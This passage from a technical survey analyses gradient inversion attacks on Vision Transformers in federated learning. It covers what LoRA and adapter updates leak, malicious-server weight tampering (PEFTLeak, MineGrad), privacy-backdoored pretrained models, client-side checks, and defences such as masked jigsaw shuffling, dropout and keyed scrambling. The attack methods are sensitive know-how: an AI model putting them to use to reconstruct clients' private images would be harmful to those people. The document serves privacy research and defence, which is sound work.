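Valadi and colleagues don't expect attacks to improve much without a new channel of leakage. For Vision Transformers with a learned position embedding, the position gradient is such a channel. One could test this directly, with little compute, by taking the ViT-B/16 update from the failed attack, computing the condition number of its position-embedding gradient, and solving the linear system.

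## Fine-tuned transformers: what low-rank and adapter updates leak

The exact solution for ViT-B/16 needs the gradients of the patch and position embeddings, which many federated clients never compute. They download a pretrained transformer, freeze it, and train only a small set of added weights, because many devices lack the processing power and bandwidth to compute and send gradients for the whole model. This is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

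Adapters and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) are two common kinds of added weights. An adapter is two small linear layers with an activation between them. Sami and colleagues place one after every attention layer and every MLP of ViT-B/16. Each adapter reduces a token's 768 channels to 64 or fewer, then expands them back to 768. At 64 channels, the 24 adapters hold about 2.4 million weights, under 3% of the model. LoRA instead adds a correction to existing weight matrices. In both cases the server receives gradients only for the added weights and, usually, for a new classification head, from which it can still read off the label.

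### The gradients of the two LoRA factors

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. With the layer's input tokens as the rows of U, the output is

Y = U(W + AB)

For a layer with d input channels and d output channels, A is a d × r matrix and B is an r × d matrix, where r is the rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the typical range of r as 1 to 64. Implementations also multiply AB by a constant, which is left out here.

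Let G hold the error signals at the output, one row per token. If the client trained W, it would send M = UᵀG. With LoRA it sends

∇A = MBᵀ = Uᵀ(GBᵀ)

∇B = AᵀM = (UA)ᵀG

The server has A and B but can't recover M, because it receives only r combinations of M's columns and r combinations of its rows. In the first training step it receives only one of these two sets, because the standard initialisation fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, which makes ∇A exactly zero.

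The low rank also hides most of the token subspace. Each column of ∇A is a weighted sum of the tokens, as in a full attention gradient, but there are only r columns. They can span the whole subspace only if r is at least the number of tokens, which is 197 for a 224-pixel photograph in ViT-B/16. The same limit applies to DAGER, which attacks text by checking a vocabulary against this subspace. Sami and colleagues found that its reconstructions got much worse once the rank fell below the sequence length of 16 tokens.

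How many numbers does the client still share? ViT-Small has 12 blocks and 384 channels, so one adapted square matrix at rank 128 adds 2 × 384 × 128 = 98,304 weights. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues put the total at about 3.5 million, against roughly 21 million for full fine-tuning. They don't name the adapted matrices, but three per block fits:

3 × 98,304 × 12 = 3,538,944

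The three could be the query, key and value matrices. Adapting one fused query-key-value matrix and the attention layer's output matrix gives the same total.

At rank 16 the total is 442,368, which gives the attacker 144 numbers for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. A shortage of equations therefore can't protect the image. For a 224×224-pixel photograph, rank 16 gives just under three numbers per unknown, and half of them are zero in the first step. At rank 4 there are fewer numbers than unknowns.

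Guo and colleagues ran gradient matching against Vision Transformers fine-tuned with LoRA and recovered low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones. That fits the count, but it isn't good evidence that LoRA caused the failure, because gradient matching without a learned prior does badly on large photographs even when the client shares every gradient.

### Why the patches come back jumbled

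Freezing the patch and position embeddings removes the attacker's best clue to patch order. As shown earlier, a reconstruction can put patches in the wrong positions, adjust their pixels to compensate, and still match every gradient except those of these two embeddings. A LoRA client doesn't send those gradients.

The patch size determines whether the match is exact. With 16-pixel patches, ViT-Small's patch embedding maps 768 pixel values to 384 channels, so suitable corrections always exist (assuming the embedding has full rank) and the scrambled image fits the shared gradient exactly. The mapping also discards half of each patch's dimensions, so pixel changes in those dimensions never reach the rest of the network and don't affect a LoRA gradient. With 4-pixel patches, the size Badiya and colleagues list for their models, a patch has only 48 pixel values. These usually can't reproduce a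 given shift in 384 channels, so a scrambled image matches only approximately.

An approximate gradient match seems to be enough to mislead an attack's search for the original image. Badiya and colleagues got jumbled patches on CIFAR-10 when they attacked a ViT-Small with rank-128 LoRA, both with gradient matching on pixels and with the generator-based attack GIAS. The arrangement of the patches varied with the random start. They attribute the jumbling to the combination of low rank and frozen position embeddings.

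### Trainable position embeddings in every block

Badiya and colleagues then let the server change the architecture by adding a trainable position embedding at the input of each later block and making the usual one at the start trainable too. Clients train these embeddings along with the LoRA matrices and return their gradients, which contain an error vector for every position in every block. Moving a patch now changes the order of these vectors, so an image with scrambled patches no longer matches the gradients.

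The attack computes one cosine distance for the position gradients and another for the LoRA and classifier gradients. The position gradients therefore count as much as all the others together, however few numbers they contain. APRIL's extra term works similarly.

This doesn't restore the exact solution. In the earlier notation, the server regains D, the error vectors at the input, but it has no S to go with them because the patch embedding is still frozen. It has to search instead, and GIAS was the search method that worked best.

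| Client's data | PSNR, frozen positions | PSNR, trained positions | SSIM, frozen | SSIM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one image | 15.77 | 25.91 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, batch of 4 | 12.10 | 20.97 | 0.126 | 0.628 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 images, 2 local steps | 11.04 | 13.12 | 0.075 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 images, 8 local steps | 10.79 | 13.58 | 0.076 | 0.237 |
| Cars, 64 pixels, one image | 9.04 | 20.78 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
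| Faces, 128 pixels, one image | 11.71 | 19.54 | 0.24 | 0.585 |
| Faces, 64 pixels, batch of 16 | 10.80 | 12.79 | 0.181 | 0.239 |
| Handwritten characters, one image | 11.31 | 22.11 | 0.180 | 0.662 |

For single images the gains are large, from 8 to 12 decibels. The first row comes from a run that initialized both LoRA factors randomly. With B initialized to zero, as is standard, the scores were 13.48 and 23.47, each a little over two decibels lower, but the gain was about the same. The drop makes sense because half of the LoRA gradient is then zero.

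Lowering the rank gave little protection. Badiya and colleagues tried ranks of 16, 32, 64 and 128, and even at rank 16, the lowest, the trained position embeddings still added 10.67 decibels. The size of a position embedding doesn't depend on the rank. On CIFAR-10 images cut into 64 patches, the twelve embeddings would supply about 300,000 numbers, compared with 442,368 from LoRA at rank 16.

Larger batches protected much better. The gain shrank to between two and three decibels when a client held 16 images and took several local steps. It's tempting to credit the local steps, but the number of images looks like the real reason. With 16 images in one batch and a single step, the attack scored 13.71, hardly better than the 13.12 to 13.58 it reached after several steps. In the multi-step tests GradViT also scored about 14.0 without any added embeddings, so by PSNR the new architecture gave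 the attacker nothing there that an older method couldn't already get. (By LPIPS, GIAS with the embeddings was still clearly ahead.)

The choice of pretrained model also mattered. The scores above come from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. When the starting model had been trained on CIFAR images instead, the position embeddings raised PSNR only from 15.08 to 17.67. Badiya and colleagues think ImageNet training gives richer features that the attack can exploit. Alternatively, a model that already classifies the client's images well may produce less distinctive gradients, which is Guo and colleagues' explanation for why trained models are harder to attack. If so, the leak should shrink as fine-tuning continues. In a full federated run without a defense, reconstructions did get worse in later rounds by PSNR and SSIM, but not by LPIPS.

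### How much the generator contributes

The same position gradients barely helped attacks without a generator. On single CIFAR-10 images, GradViT's score rose from 15.03 to 16.62 decibels, while APRIL's fell from 12.75 to 12.03 and improved only slightly on the other two measures. So the gain depends on the prior, and the generator may simply be producing plausible images.

The handwritten characters are good evidence against that. The generator in that test was trained only on CIFAR photographs, yet PSNR nearly doubled, so the shapes must have come from the gradient. GIAS adjusts the generator's weights to fit each gradient, which lets it reconstruct images unlike those the generator was trained on. The generator probably helps by making the search move through coherent images instead of changing pixels one at a time.

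The face results need more caution. The generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, and the client's portraits came from CelebA, the larger collection from which CelebA-HQ was made. Badiya and colleagues describe the two datasets as non-overlapping, but separate photographs could still show the same celebrities.

### Is a server that prescribes the leak still honest?

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it discloses the design and plants no harmful weights. They would also consider a server malicious if it handed out a worse model to spy on clients, so they check that their model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one.

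Accuracy improves only slightly. With LoRA on CIFAR-10, it rose from 97.7% to 97.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the car images, it rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. These results show that the server isn't degrading the model, but they give a client little reason to accept several hundred thousand extra shared numbers.

Other definitions are stricter. Under *TIGER*'s definition, a server that adds embeddings to amplify leakage seems to count as malicious. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, likewise class attacks that insert extra layers as active, meaning the server interferes instead of only watching.

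I would decide whether a server counts as honest-but-curious by why it chose the design, although clients can't observe that reason. Researchers had already proposed layer-wise position embeddings to improve accuracy, so a server could adopt them in good faith and only later decide to attack the updates. I would call that server honest-but-curious, but not one that chose the embeddings because they leak, even though both run the same attack on the same updates.

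The distinction hardly matters to the client, since the updates are identical. Carletti and colleagues note that inserted layers are easy to notice because participants agree on the architecture beforehand. Here the agreed architecture is itself the problem, so the client has to check which gradients the agreement requires it to send, not whether the model matches the agreement. The client can accept the added embeddings but freeze them, though this may reduce accuracy, which fell to 81.5% on the car images but stayed at 97.7% on CIFAR-10.

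### What a malicious server gains

A server that tampers with weights can get around batch averaging, which stops the closed-form attacks. PEFTLeak (Sami et al.) does this with adapters. It divides a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, the same calculation that recovers the input of a fully connected layer. In an ordinary adapter, many tokens activate each neuron, so the division gives a useless mixture of them, but it recovers a token exactly if no other token activates the neuron.

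The malicious server alters the frozen weights so that patches reach the adapters almost unchanged, and sets the adapters so that different neurons respond to different patches. To set the adapters this way, it needs a public dataset with roughly the same patch statistics as the client's images. It can then recover many patches from a batch without any search.

From a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 images, the attack recovered 110 of 128 patches. On 224-pixel ImageNet photographs with 196 patches each, it recovered 90% of the patches from batches of eight and 62.6% from batches of 64. None of the attacks described so far that assume an honest-but-curious server recovers nearly as much from large photographs.

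Narrow adapters slow this attack but don't stop it. With eight channels instead of 64, one round revealed a single patch of an example image. But the server resends the adapters every round and can target different patches each time, so it recovered the whole image after five rounds.

Attacking LoRA requires a different method, because no activation function follows its matrices to separate tokens. In MineGrad, by Sami and colleagues, the attacker tampers with both the pretrained weights and the LoRA matrices so that a single token dominates each column of one LoRA gradient. With rank 4, the attacker recovers four tokens per matrix and collects the rest from other layers. On Vision Transformers with this rank, reconstructed images had an average LPIPS of 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.21 for CIFAR-100.

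Batching weakens MineGrad more than it weakens PEFTLeak. The attacker gets an average of tokens from different examples and, for text, searches for the vocabulary entries that best explain it. This search recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens from batches of 64 texts. It doesn't work for images, which have no vocabulary to search.

Badiya and colleagues compared PEFTLeak with their own generator-based attack on CIFAR-10. For single images, their attack had a much higher PSNR, 25.91 against 16.25, and almost equal SSIM. For batches of 32, PEFTLeak had a higher PSNR, 14.36 against 11.83, and a much higher SSIM, 0.585 against 0.110. The generator-based attack had better LPIPS at every batch size, perhaps because a generator fills the frame with natural texture even when the content is wrong, whereas PEFTLeak leaves missing patches blank.

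### Tampering before the federation starts

The attacker can also be someone other than the server. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes a tampered pretrained model and sees only the final weights, never the gradients. Later training steps would normally overwrite anything an early step had stored, so the attacker builds neurons that each store an image only once. The first image to activate such a neuron changes its weights, and the same change switches the neuron off, so the image stays in the weights until training ends.

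They fine-tuned a tampered ViT-B/32 on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from the fine-tuned model. The model reached 83% test accuracy. Tampering lowered accuracy, but they suggest an attacker could make up for this by releasing a larger model. The method is also fragile because a neuron that fails to switch off can ruin the training run, and they report only runs in which that didn't happen.

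Feng and Tramèr assume that the victim trains every weight and leave LoRA to future work. Their neurons, as built, couldn't store anything in a LoRA client's model because the weights meant to hold the image are frozen. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning therefore does protect the client against this attack. But the same frozen weights can carry MineGrad's or PEFTLeak's tampering unchanged throughout training.

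### What clients can check

Clients can often detect tampering if they check for it. Carletti and colleagues studied four recent attacks that alter only weights and proposed two groups of checks that a client can run without changing the protocol.

In the first, the client examines the weights. Attacks designed by hand tend to make the neurons in a layer compute the same function or multiples of it, which ordinary training almost never does. The client measures how much the weights differ between neurons, whether the weight matrix has an unusually low rank, how varied its values are, and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced.

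Some attackers instead find their weights by optimisation, which leaves no such pattern. To detect these attacks, the client compares the new model's losses on its own data with those of the model it trained in its last round. It looks for four signs: an extreme loss on one example, a jump in the number of outliers, a heavier tail, and greater relative variation. It refuses to train if, for instance, two of them appear. In one test, accuracy on a client's 64 examples collapsed in the round when the server sent a manipulated model.

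Carletti and colleagues report that the checks work against the attacks they studied, which didn't include PEFTLeak or MineGrad. PEFTLeak should fail the first group of checks, since it gives many neurons in an adapter identical weights. But LoRA's matrix B starts as all zeros even when the server is honest. It then has identical neurons, rank zero and no variety, so a client applying these checks to it would reject an honest server in the first round. The thresholds would need an exception for new LoRA matrices, and the client would have to examine the frozen weights separately.

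Comparing losses also fails in a new client's first round, because the client has no earlier model to compare with, and MineGrad needs only one round. Sami and colleagues don't try to preserve the model's accuracy. They argue that they don't have to, because phones train in the background, often overnight, and the server may already have the data by the time anyone notices a bad model.

Wang and Li (2025) argue the opposite in *Hear No Evil*: such attacks are limited in practice, and basic monitoring often exposes them. The disagreement is mostly about whether clients will do that monitoring. They also propose a lightweight check that runs before local training begins. This answers the one-round argument, because a client that stops after the check never sends a gradient.

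A simpler precaution is for model trainers to publish checksums of their pretrained models, as recommended in a second paper titled *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), on poisoned models that reveal whether a particular example was in the training data. A client can then confirm that the frozen weights from the server are the ones the original trainer released. This would expose a server that had altered a public model, including for MineGrad or PEFTLeak, even in the first round. It wouldn't help if the original trainer tampered with the model, or if the server itself pretrained the model on private data and there is no public copy to compare.

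## Defences that change the transformer

A Vision Transformer's gradients leak training images even when the client checks the weights it receives and rejects tampered models. One group of defences changes the network, or how clients train it, so that the gradients reveal less about the images. Several target the position embedding, because its gradient contains a separate error vector for each patch, which makes exact recovery possible.

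### Fixing the position embedding

Lu and colleagues proposed a simple defence against their own APRIL attack that rules out exact recovery. Clients either use a fixed position embedding, which has no gradient, or train the embedding but don't send its gradient to the server.

Lu and colleagues describe the defence as practical and low in overhead, but they give no accuracy figures for it, and they credit learnable position embeddings with a "prominent accuracy raise" over fixed ones. The loss in accuracy is probably small for clients that fine-tune a pretrained model, since they can freeze the position embedding learned in pretraining, as LoRA clients normally do. Training from scratch with a fixed embedding could reduce accuracy more.

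If the gradient for the position embeddings stays on the client, the server can't average those embeddings across clients. Each client ends up with its own version, and a new client has none that fits the current model.

### Twin data

Without the position gradient, ordinary gradient matching produced only the meaningless twin data described earlier. Lu and colleagues therefore concluded that fixing the position embedding protects against "all kinds of attacks".

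Lu and colleagues tested whether twin data appear simply because the attacker has fewer gradient values to match. They used MNIST digits and a four-layer transformer with 7,123,210 parameters, of which the position embedding has only 6,528. They restored the position embedding's gradient and instead withheld the gradients of one encoder layer, trying each of the four layers in turn. This removed 590,208 values, about 90 times as many, but no twin data appeared.

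The paper describes the control as leaving out a whole encoder layer, but 590,208 parameters is exactly the size of one layer's attention matrices and output bias. A whole layer, including its MLP, has about 1.77 million. The control still answers the objection, because the attacker did better despite losing far more gradient values.

The difference probably arises because only the position gradient has a separate entry for each patch. Gradients of attention weights are sums over all tokens, and the other three layers add more sums of this kind.

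Twin data don't prove that the image is unrecoverable, though. Without the position gradient, the attacker still had more than 9,000 gradient entries for each of a digit's 784 pixels. The search may have stopped at an image whose gradients match closely but not exactly. Lu and colleagues also used plain gradient matching, without an image prior to steer the search away from meaningless pictures.

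### What a fixed embedding leaves exposed

GradViT, which uses strong priors, can work without the position gradient. It lost only about two decibels when it matched only the attention gradients of ViT-B/16. That test also left out the MLP and patch-embedding gradients, so withholding the position gradient alone should remove no more information than the test did.

A fixed position embedding prevents exact recovery of single images and makes it harder to work out where patches belong, but it doesn't prevent gradient matching with good priors. An attacker can also still use the patch-embedding gradient, which confines the patches to a subspace when the batch is small. A server that designs the model can undo the defence by specifying trainable position embeddings, as Badiya and colleagues did with LoRA.

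Lu and colleagues' other architectural defence, narrowing the network, is less practical. It gave solid protection when the width was about half the number of patches. A 224-pixel photograph split into 16-pixel patches has 196 of them, so the network would have to be about 98 channels wide, and even the tiny version of ViT has 192 channels.

### Does removing position embeddings make things worse?

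Liu, Ren and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Chain of Gradient Leakage in Vision Transformers* (2022) that removing the position embedding increases the risk, even if the embedding is the weak point. They trained DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer, with and without position embeddings, and ran APRIL's closed-form attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on copies with some patches shuffled. They then compared each reconstruction with the image the client had used.

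| Network | Client's image | MSE (lower is closer) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | original | 0.0350 | 18.94 | 0.518 | 0.377 |
| DeiT-S without position embeddings | original | 0.0379 | 20.22 | 0.591 | 0.269 |
| DeiT-S | shuffled | 0.0391 | 17.60 | 0.599 | 0.336 |
| DeiT-S without position embeddings | shuffled | 0.0379 | 20.25 | 0.666 | 0.237 |

On the original photographs, leakage was higher without position embeddings when measured by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but slightly lower when measured by mean squared error or by comparing the images' frequencies. Removing the embeddings also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.5%.

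These results seem to contradict Lu and colleagues, but the two rows for the network without position embeddings have a problem. As shown earlier, such a network produces the same weight gradients whatever order the patches are in. Consistent with this, no image's predicted class changed when Liu and colleagues shuffled half of the patches in their own test. The original and shuffled photographs therefore have the same gradient, and an attacker could not tell from it which one the client held. Yet the reconstructions matched the original arrangement in one test and the shuffled arrangement in the other, both at about 20 decibels.

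The attack must have had some other source of information about position, because APRIL's formula needs the gradient of the position embedding. Liu and colleagues don't explain what they used when there was no embedding. They may have set the embedding to zero but still given the attack its gradient. The attack would then work normally, because the leak comes from the embedding's gradient, not its values.

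If so, the two findings are compatible. The attack failed when Lu and colleagues withheld the position gradient, but it succeeded when Liu and colleagues removed the position information from the network, possibly because the gradient was still available. Removing the position embedding entirely also stops APRIL, because the client then has no position gradient to send, but it lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Freezing the embedding stops the same attack and keeps the position information.

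### Masked Jigsaw Puzzle

Liu and colleagues' own defence keeps the position embedding but disrupts it during training. Their reasoning is that an attack works because different images produce different gradients. If a network responded in much the same way to an image and its shuffled copy, one gradient would fit many arrangements. They call the method Masked Jigsaw Puzzle (MJP) and developed it further in a conference paper of that name. For each training image, the client follows these steps:

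1. It selects a share γ of the patch positions at random.
2. It shuffles the patches in those positions among themselves.
3. It replaces the position embeddings there with a single learned vector, p_unk, which stands for "position unknown".
4. For the other positions, it adds a penalty to the loss that rewards embeddings from which a small extra network can predict the patch's row and column.

The total loss is

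L = L_class + 0.01 · L_position

where L_class is the usual classification loss and L_position is the average error in the predicted rows and columns.

MJP didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet. It raised DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.5% and left Swin-T at 81.3%. In Ye and colleagues' later extension, DeiT-B went from 81.8% to 82.0%. The masking is essential, because shuffling patches while keeping their usual position embeddings lowered DeiT-S to 79.2%. Using the shared vector brought it to 80.1%, and adding the position penalty brought it to 80.5%. Each epoch took about 2% longer with MJP. These figures come from ordinary central training, so they don't measure how MJP affects accuracy in federated learning.

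The closed-form attack did much worse against a DeiT-S trained with MJP.

| Client's image | Reconstruction compared with | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 11.52 | 0.405 | 0.655 |
| shuffled | shuffled | 11.66 | 0.449 | 0.652 |
| shuffled | original | 8.07 | 0.088 | 0.895 |

The two papers disagree about how much shuffling this involved. Liu and colleagues give γ as 0.9 for the shuffled images, while Ye and colleagues print the same scores but give γ as 0.27. The accuracy tests differ in the same way, with 80.3% listed at 0.9 in the first paper and at 0.27 in the second. If the second paper corrects the first, the client moved about 53 of the 196 patches, not 176.

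### Why the closed-form test may overstate MJP's protection

The result in the first row of the table is hard to explain, because the client didn't shuffle anything. APRIL's equations hold for any weights, so training a network differently shouldn't defeat them unless it makes the error vectors nearly linearly dependent.

The position penalty could be responsible. It adds its own gradient to the position embedding, so the position gradient no longer equals the error vectors. Liu and colleagues don't state whether the client's loss included this penalty during the attack. If it did, the protection is weak, because the extra gradient depends only on weights the server has, so the server can calculate and subtract it.

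Another result needs caution. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on shuffled images without the shared vector p_unk. Accuracy on those images fell from 62.9% to 40.6%, but all five attack scores stayed the same to the last printed digit. Either p_unk had no effect on the attack or one row of the table is a copy of the other.

The gradient itself shows what MJP can hide. For a shuffled position, the client uses p_unk instead of the position's own embedding, so the server receives only the sum of the error vectors over all shuffled positions. For every other position it still receives the individual error vector. The patch-embedding gradient splits accordingly:

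S = Σ (unshuffled) δᵢᵀxᵢ + Σ (shuffled) δᵢᵀxᵢ

As before, xᵢ is a patch and δᵢ its error vector. The server knows every δᵢ in the first sum and none in the second. With a single image and independent error vectors and patches, it can still recover most of the first group:

1. It removes from S all the channel directions that the known error vectors span. What remains comes only from the shuffled patches, and its rows span the same subspace as those patches.
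2. It removes that subspace from the pixel side of S. The second sum disappears, and the server solves the first as usual.

The result is every unshuffled patch, minus the part that lies in the subspace spanned by the shuffled patches. When γ is 0.03, the setting that gave DeiT-S its best accuracy, about six patches are shuffled. The server then recovers 762 of the 768 dimensions of each of the other 190 patches and knows where each patch belongs. The six missing dimensions could include much of a patch's average colour, but an attacker could estimate them by matching the borders of neighbouring patches.

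With 53 shuffled patches, the server would still recover 715 dimensions of each of the other 143 patches. So MJP hides the shuffled patches fairly well from this kind of attack but does little to hide the rest of the image. This calculation assumes exact gradients, and neither paper tests an attack adapted to MJP.

### Gradient matching against MJP

Ye and colleagues also tested MJP against an attack that searches for the image. They rebuilt the attack from published descriptions because its code wasn't available, and they acknowledge that their version isn't optimal. MJP made very little difference on a ViT-S.

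| Network and image | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, original image | 14.25 | 0.616 |
| ViT-S with MJP, original image | 14.20 | 0.611 |
| ViT-S with MJP, shuffled image | 13.71 | 0.654 |

In the last row, the comparison is with the original image. Ye and colleagues conclude that MJP protects better on every measure, but SSIM rose from 0.336 to 0.373, which by their definition means a closer reconstruction. An improvement of half a decibel over a weak baseline is poor evidence that MJP would stop GradViT.

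Their results on text are stronger, at least when the client shuffles heavily. They attacked a small four-layer language model trained on restaurant and business reviews. At a shuffle ratio of 0.9, MJP cut the share of correctly recovered tokens from 42% to 1%, and running the attack for 30,000 iterations instead of 5,000 raised that share only to 3%. But in one example, with a ratio of 0.1 and 100,000 iterations, the attack recovered most of a patient's review of a doctor, with the words largely in order. Even at 0.5, the ratio they recommend for accuracy, the attack still recovered many words.

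### Dropout

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting, and it hinders gradient matching at no extra cost. In each training step, a dropout layer sets a random share p of its inputs to zero and scales up the rest:

z → (z ⊙ ψ) / (1 − p)

Here ψ is the mask, a list of zeros and ones that the client draws anew each time. To compute a matching dummy gradient, the attacker would need the same masks. If the attacker draws new random masks in every iteration, the dummy gradient changes randomly between iterations. If the attacker switches dropout off, the dummy gradient is stable but comes from a different network than the client's.

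*Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) measured the effect by using the attack of Geiping and colleagues to reconstruct single CIFAR-10 images from a small Vision Transformer with four blocks and 4-pixel patches. In some attacks, the attacker also had the client's exact masks.

| Dropout rate | Accuracy | SSIM, masks unknown | SSIM, masks known |
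|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5% | 0.87 | – |
| 0.25 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 67.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 45.1% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

At a rate of 0.25, dropout improved accuracy by six percentage points and reduced the reconstruction to noise. But an attacker who knew the dropout masks did better than one attacking a network without dropout. Scheliga and colleagues suggest this is because the zeros in the client's gradient and the dummy gradient already match, which leaves fewer values to fit.

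An attacker could learn the dropout masks if the server chose the random seed for local training, for example to make runs reproducible. Clients that rely on dropout for defence should therefore draw their masks from randomness the server can't predict.

### Estimating the masks

Usually the server doesn't know the masks, but it does know where the dropout layers are and what rate they use. In the Dropout Inversion Attack, Scheliga and colleagues treat the masks as further unknowns and search for them together with the image:

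minimise over x′ and ψ′: D(g′(x′, ψ′), g) + λ₁·TV(x′) + λ₂·R(ψ′)

D is the distance between the dummy gradient g′ and the client's gradient g. TV is the usual smoothness penalty, and R penalises masks whose share of zeros differs from the known dropout rate. Each estimated mask starts as random zeros and ones. The search then adjusts its entries to any value between 0 and 1, because forcing them back to 0 or 1 made the search unstable.

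The Dropout Inversion Attack largely undid the protection that dropout gave single images. On ImageNet photographs and ViT-B/16 with a dropout rate of 0.1, it scored an SSIM of 0.72, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack scored 0.56 without dropout.

That 0.56 is far above the 0.029 that Lu and colleagues reported for the same attack on a transformer of this design, and the 0.017 that Valadi and colleagues reported for their attack on ViT-B/16. One likely reason is that Scheliga and colleagues attacked randomly initialised networks, which Guo and colleagues found easier to invert than trained ones. The test shows that dropout doesn't protect an untrained transformer, but a trained one might still resist the search.

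Larger batches weaken the attack because each image has its own masks. On the small transformer, SSIM fell below 0.6 for batches of four or more at dropout rates of 0.5 and above. In ViT-B/16, dropout on the hidden layer of each MLP alone would add about 7.3 million mask entries per image (197 × 3,072 × 12). With a batch of 12, the unknown pixels and mask entries would outnumber the 86 million entries of the gradient. The true masks contain only zeros and ones, so this isn't a strict limit, but it shows roughly how quickly the search grows.

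Local training steps should have a similar effect, since the client draws new masks each time. Scheliga and colleagues tested only one step.

Dropout protected their convolutional networks less to begin with. They placed a single dropout layer just before the classifier of a ResNet-18, so the attacker lacked only one mask, and the gradients of the other layers still leaked a good deal of information. At a rate of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered SSIM from 0.64 to 0.28, but the new attack raised it to 0.71. The transformer has dropout layers in every block, which probably explains much of the difference.

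Dropout doesn't prevent exact recovery of a single image from a client that trains and shares both embeddings, unless the masks happen to make the error vectors linearly dependent. Dropout changes the error vectors, but the server can read the changed vectors from the position gradient. The equations linking them to the patches stay the same, so the server can still solve for the patches.

Dropout can help some closed-form attacks. According to Scheliga and colleagues, Enthoven and Al-Ars found that dropout after the first fully connected layer made it easier to recover images from larger batches. This may be because fewer images then share each active neuron, so their contributions mix less.

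### Changing the network's components

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the parts of the network that they linked to leakage in their experiments. Based on their 14-step comparison, a defender could restore the activations that interrupt the skip connections, replace separate patches with overlapping filters, and use batch normalisation.

The activations look most promising because they made the largest difference in that comparison. But the comparison covered only small images, one attack and a convolutional network without attention, so the benefit for ViT-B/16 is uncertain. Any benefit would also be limited to attacks that search for the image. Like dropout, extra activations in later layers change the error vectors but not the equations that reveal a single image.

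Overlapping filters could help against exact recovery if a few convolutional layers came before the position embedding. Solving the equations would then give the attacker only the features that enter the last of these layers, and the attacker would still have to invert the earlier layers to recover the pixels. R-GAP shows that inverting convolutional layers is sometimes possible, so this defence would make exact recovery harder but would not rule it out.

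Batch normalisation could make inversion easier unless clients keep its running averages private, because those averages can reveal the batch's exact statistics. Zhang and colleagues' attack didn't use them.

Someone would also have to pretrain the modified transformer, because most clients start from pretrained weights, and weights trained for one set of components generally don't work with another. Many of the features that increase leakage are also used because they improved accuracy or made training easier.

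Dropout looked like an almost perfect defence until Scheliga and colleagues built an attack for it. They conclude that such architectural features "cannot be assumed to sufficiently protect client privacy". A new arrangement of activations would likewise need testing against an attack that takes the change into account.

### Scrambling patches with a secret key

Clients can also scramble their images before training. MJP uses a new shuffle each time, but a keyed scheme applies the same secret rearrangement to every image. A Vision Transformer suits keyed scrambling because its first layer treats each patch as a list of numbers in no particular order.

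Suppose the key is a matrix K that rearranges the 768 pixel values of a patch, so that patch x becomes xK. If the patch embedding changes from E to K⁻¹E, the token comes out the same:

(xK)(K⁻¹E) = xE

Clients can also use the key to rearrange the patches within the image. They then rearrange the position embeddings in the same way, so the tokens keep their original values in a new order. The class scores don't change, so in principle scrambling doesn't reduce accuracy. A convolutional network can't be adjusted this way, because its filters combine neighbouring pixels, which scrambling separates.

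When Liu and colleagues shuffled both the patches and the pixels inside them, DeiT-S lost 4.9 percentage points. They don't specify whether every image had the same shuffle, which the algebra above requires. Clients would also have to crop and flip their images before scrambling them for the algebra to hold.

Gradient inversion still works against this defence, but it recovers the scrambled image instead of the original. In Liu and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ViT-S, the closed-form attack recovered shuffled photographs at 18.4 decibels, not far below the 19.3 it scored on unshuffled ones. If the key only reorders patches, each recovered patch is still a readable piece of the photograph, and the attacker can try to reassemble them by comparing edges. That can take a lot of computation, but a single patch may already show something private. Scrambling the pixels inside each patch removes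 these clues.

The key is hard to protect in federated learning because the server averages the clients' patch embeddings, which only works if all clients use the same K. A single client that colludes with the server, or a fake client that the server enrols, can therefore reveal the key that every client uses.

A server may also be able to recover the key from the model itself. If clients start from a public pretrained transformer, the rows of K⁻¹E are the rows of the public matrix E in a different order. A server that has both matrices can match their rows to find the key. It can also find the order of the patches by comparing the position embeddings with the public ones.

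Training from scratch removes the public copy, but learned position embeddings could still reveal the patch order. Ye and colleagues show that neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, and that three dimensions capture 54.6% of the variation in DeiT-S's position embeddings. With a fixed scramble, patches that were neighbours in the original image should still learn similar embeddings, wherever the key puts them. The server could use those similarities to rebuild the grid, up to a rotation or reflection. Clients could prevent this by fixing the position embedding at values unrelated to the image's layout, which would also withhold the gradient that APRIL needs.

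## Defences that alter or hide the shared update

A client can also leave the network unchanged and instead add noise to the update it sends, leave parts out, or encrypt it so that the server can add up the clients' updates without reading them. Noise lowers the model's accuracy, but noise calibrated by the rules of differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

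### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a client runs the same randomised procedure M on two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's data. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be almost equally likely in both cases. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, give the standard definition, which must hold for every such pair and every set of outcomes O:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O]

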